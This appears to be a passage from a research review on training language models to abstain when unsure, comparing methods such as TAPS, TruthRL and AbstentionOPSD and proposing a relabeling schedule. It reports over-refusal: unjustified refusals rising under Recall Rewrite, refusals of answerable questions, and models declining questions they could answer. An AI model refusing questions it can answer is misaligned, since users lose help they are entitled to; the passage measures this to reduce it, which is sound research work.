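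Some of the extra refusals were unjustified. On a test that replaces words in real questions with invented concepts, Recall Rewrite raised the model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 50.7% to 79.1%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 67.7% to 62.6%.

Recall Rewrite needs about 115 sampled answers per training response, and Becker and colleagues say that large datasets would need a check that takes less compute. Recall Rewrite's single pass uses five prompt wordings, so a label depends less on one lucky or unlucky prompt than in most short-answer labeling.

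### Labeling once, after training

Developers can avoid outdated labels by putting the labeling pass last. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, TAPS, which fits its probe after training, on the trained model's graded answers. Like the system Che and colleagues propose, TAPS trains the model only to answer correctly and withholds answers whose predicted confidence is below a threshold.

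For a fair comparison, the threshold was set so that TAPS answered the same share of questions as each rival, and each method was scored by the share of its answers that were wrong. Averaged over three models and three question sets, R-Tuning, which uses one pass of refusal fine-tuning, got 29.0% wrong, and TAPS got 20.9% wrong. The starting models also did better than R-Tuning, getting 24.8% wrong with no further training and a probe fitted on similar labels as a filter.

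TAPS beat TruthRL by only 1.5 points on average, and the gain came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, TAPS did 0.3 points worse. TAPS is easier to adjust, though, because developers can change how often it answers by moving the threshold. Retraining TruthRL with different refusal rewards changed the share of questions answered by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

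TAPS is probably the most important baseline for a relabeling loop. Its labels describe the final model, so they go out of date only if developers train that model again.

### Ten training steps on one problem

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, November 2026) used one problem and no labels to train models to abstain. The problem is to find the price of a payphone call, but the initial rate is missing. At each of ten steps, the model writes 32 responses. A frozen copy of the same model reads them with an added instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain otherwise. Training moves the model's word-by-word probabilities toward those of the instructed copy.

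The test had 744 questions, some answerable and some not. The table gives the percentage each model handled correctly, by answering or refusing as appropriate.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.7 | 66.9 | 68.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 75.5 | 81.9 | 83.9 |
| One epoch on 1,120 mixed problems | 75.4 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| Ten steps on one problem | 73.1 | 86.6 | 87.4 |

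The smallest model peaked at 80.4 after four steps and then got worse. In the two larger models, refusals of answerable questions rose from zero to 3.2% and 2.6%. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on just one of six other unanswerable problems gave scores from 66.7 to 83.9, depending on the problem. Training on 672 unanswerable problems gave 86.0, so most of the advantage over the mixed set probably came from leaving out answerable problems.

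These results concern missing premises, not gaps in the model's knowledge, so the labels can't drift, just as they can't for Deng and colleagues' unanswerable questions. The starting model could also already detect the omission. A probe fitted before training separated answerable from unanswerable problems with an average AUC of 0.957, and the same frozen probe scored 0.955 afterwards. Li and Gu expect developers to need a stronger teacher or a way to look up facts when the model doesn't detect its own factual errors.

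A little training can make a model willing to refuse, so extra relabeling passes are worth running only if they improve the choice of which questions to refuse.

### A schedule for a fixed budget

The schedule below is a recommendation based on the evidence so far, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. It assumes an answer key, 10,000 training questions, 1,000 separate evaluation questions, and a budget of 300,000 graded answers. Every labeling pass uses ten forced answers per question.

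| Step | Graded answers | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Label all training questions with the starting model | 100,000 | always |
| Label a random 1,000 of them again | 10,000 | always, to measure noise |
| Evaluate on held-out questions, with and without forcing | 2,000 | before training and after each round |
| Label the same random 1,000 twice with the new model | 20,000 | after each round |
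| Relabel questions that had two to eight correct answers | about 40,000 | if drift exceeds 2.6 points |
| Relabel all training questions instead | 100,000 | if drift exceeds 2 points among questions that had 0, 1, 9 or 10 correct |

Before any refusal training, the team should use the first pass to fit a probe and measure how well it filters the starting model's answers, which requires almost nothing extra. If the refusal-trained model can't beat that filter at the same share of questions answered, training for accuracy and then fitting a new probe is probably a better use of the budget than further relabeling.

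For the first round of fine-tuning, the team should leave out questions with four to six correct answers, since their labels are close to random. It should then measure drift on the random sample and stop relabeling if drift stays below both the 2.6-point and 2-point triggers. The 2.6-point trigger is the noise limit from the stopping rule. The 2-point trigger is lower because questions at the extremes have less noisy labels.

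The model may refuse many questions it could answer even when the labels have barely changed. Relabeling won't fix that, so the team should instead change the share of "I don't know" examples or the threshold.

If either trigger is met, the team relabels questions and fine-tunes the starting model again, adding back any omitted questions that now have clear labels. A third labeling pass is justified only if drift is still above a trigger and the last round improved the held-out score by more than its sampling error. Including checks, the first two rounds use about 196,000 graded answers if the second pass is partial, which leaves enough of the budget for a full third pass. If the second pass is full, they use about 256,000, which leaves enough for a partial third pass.

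A team that also uses a correctness probe can reuse the forced answers from the random sample to check whether the probe needs refitting. With GRPO, the team can skip the full labeling passes and force answers to 500 held-out questions every 50 steps. If accuracy on the refused questions rises between checks, the team should return to the last good checkpoint and reduce the reward for refusing before resuming training.
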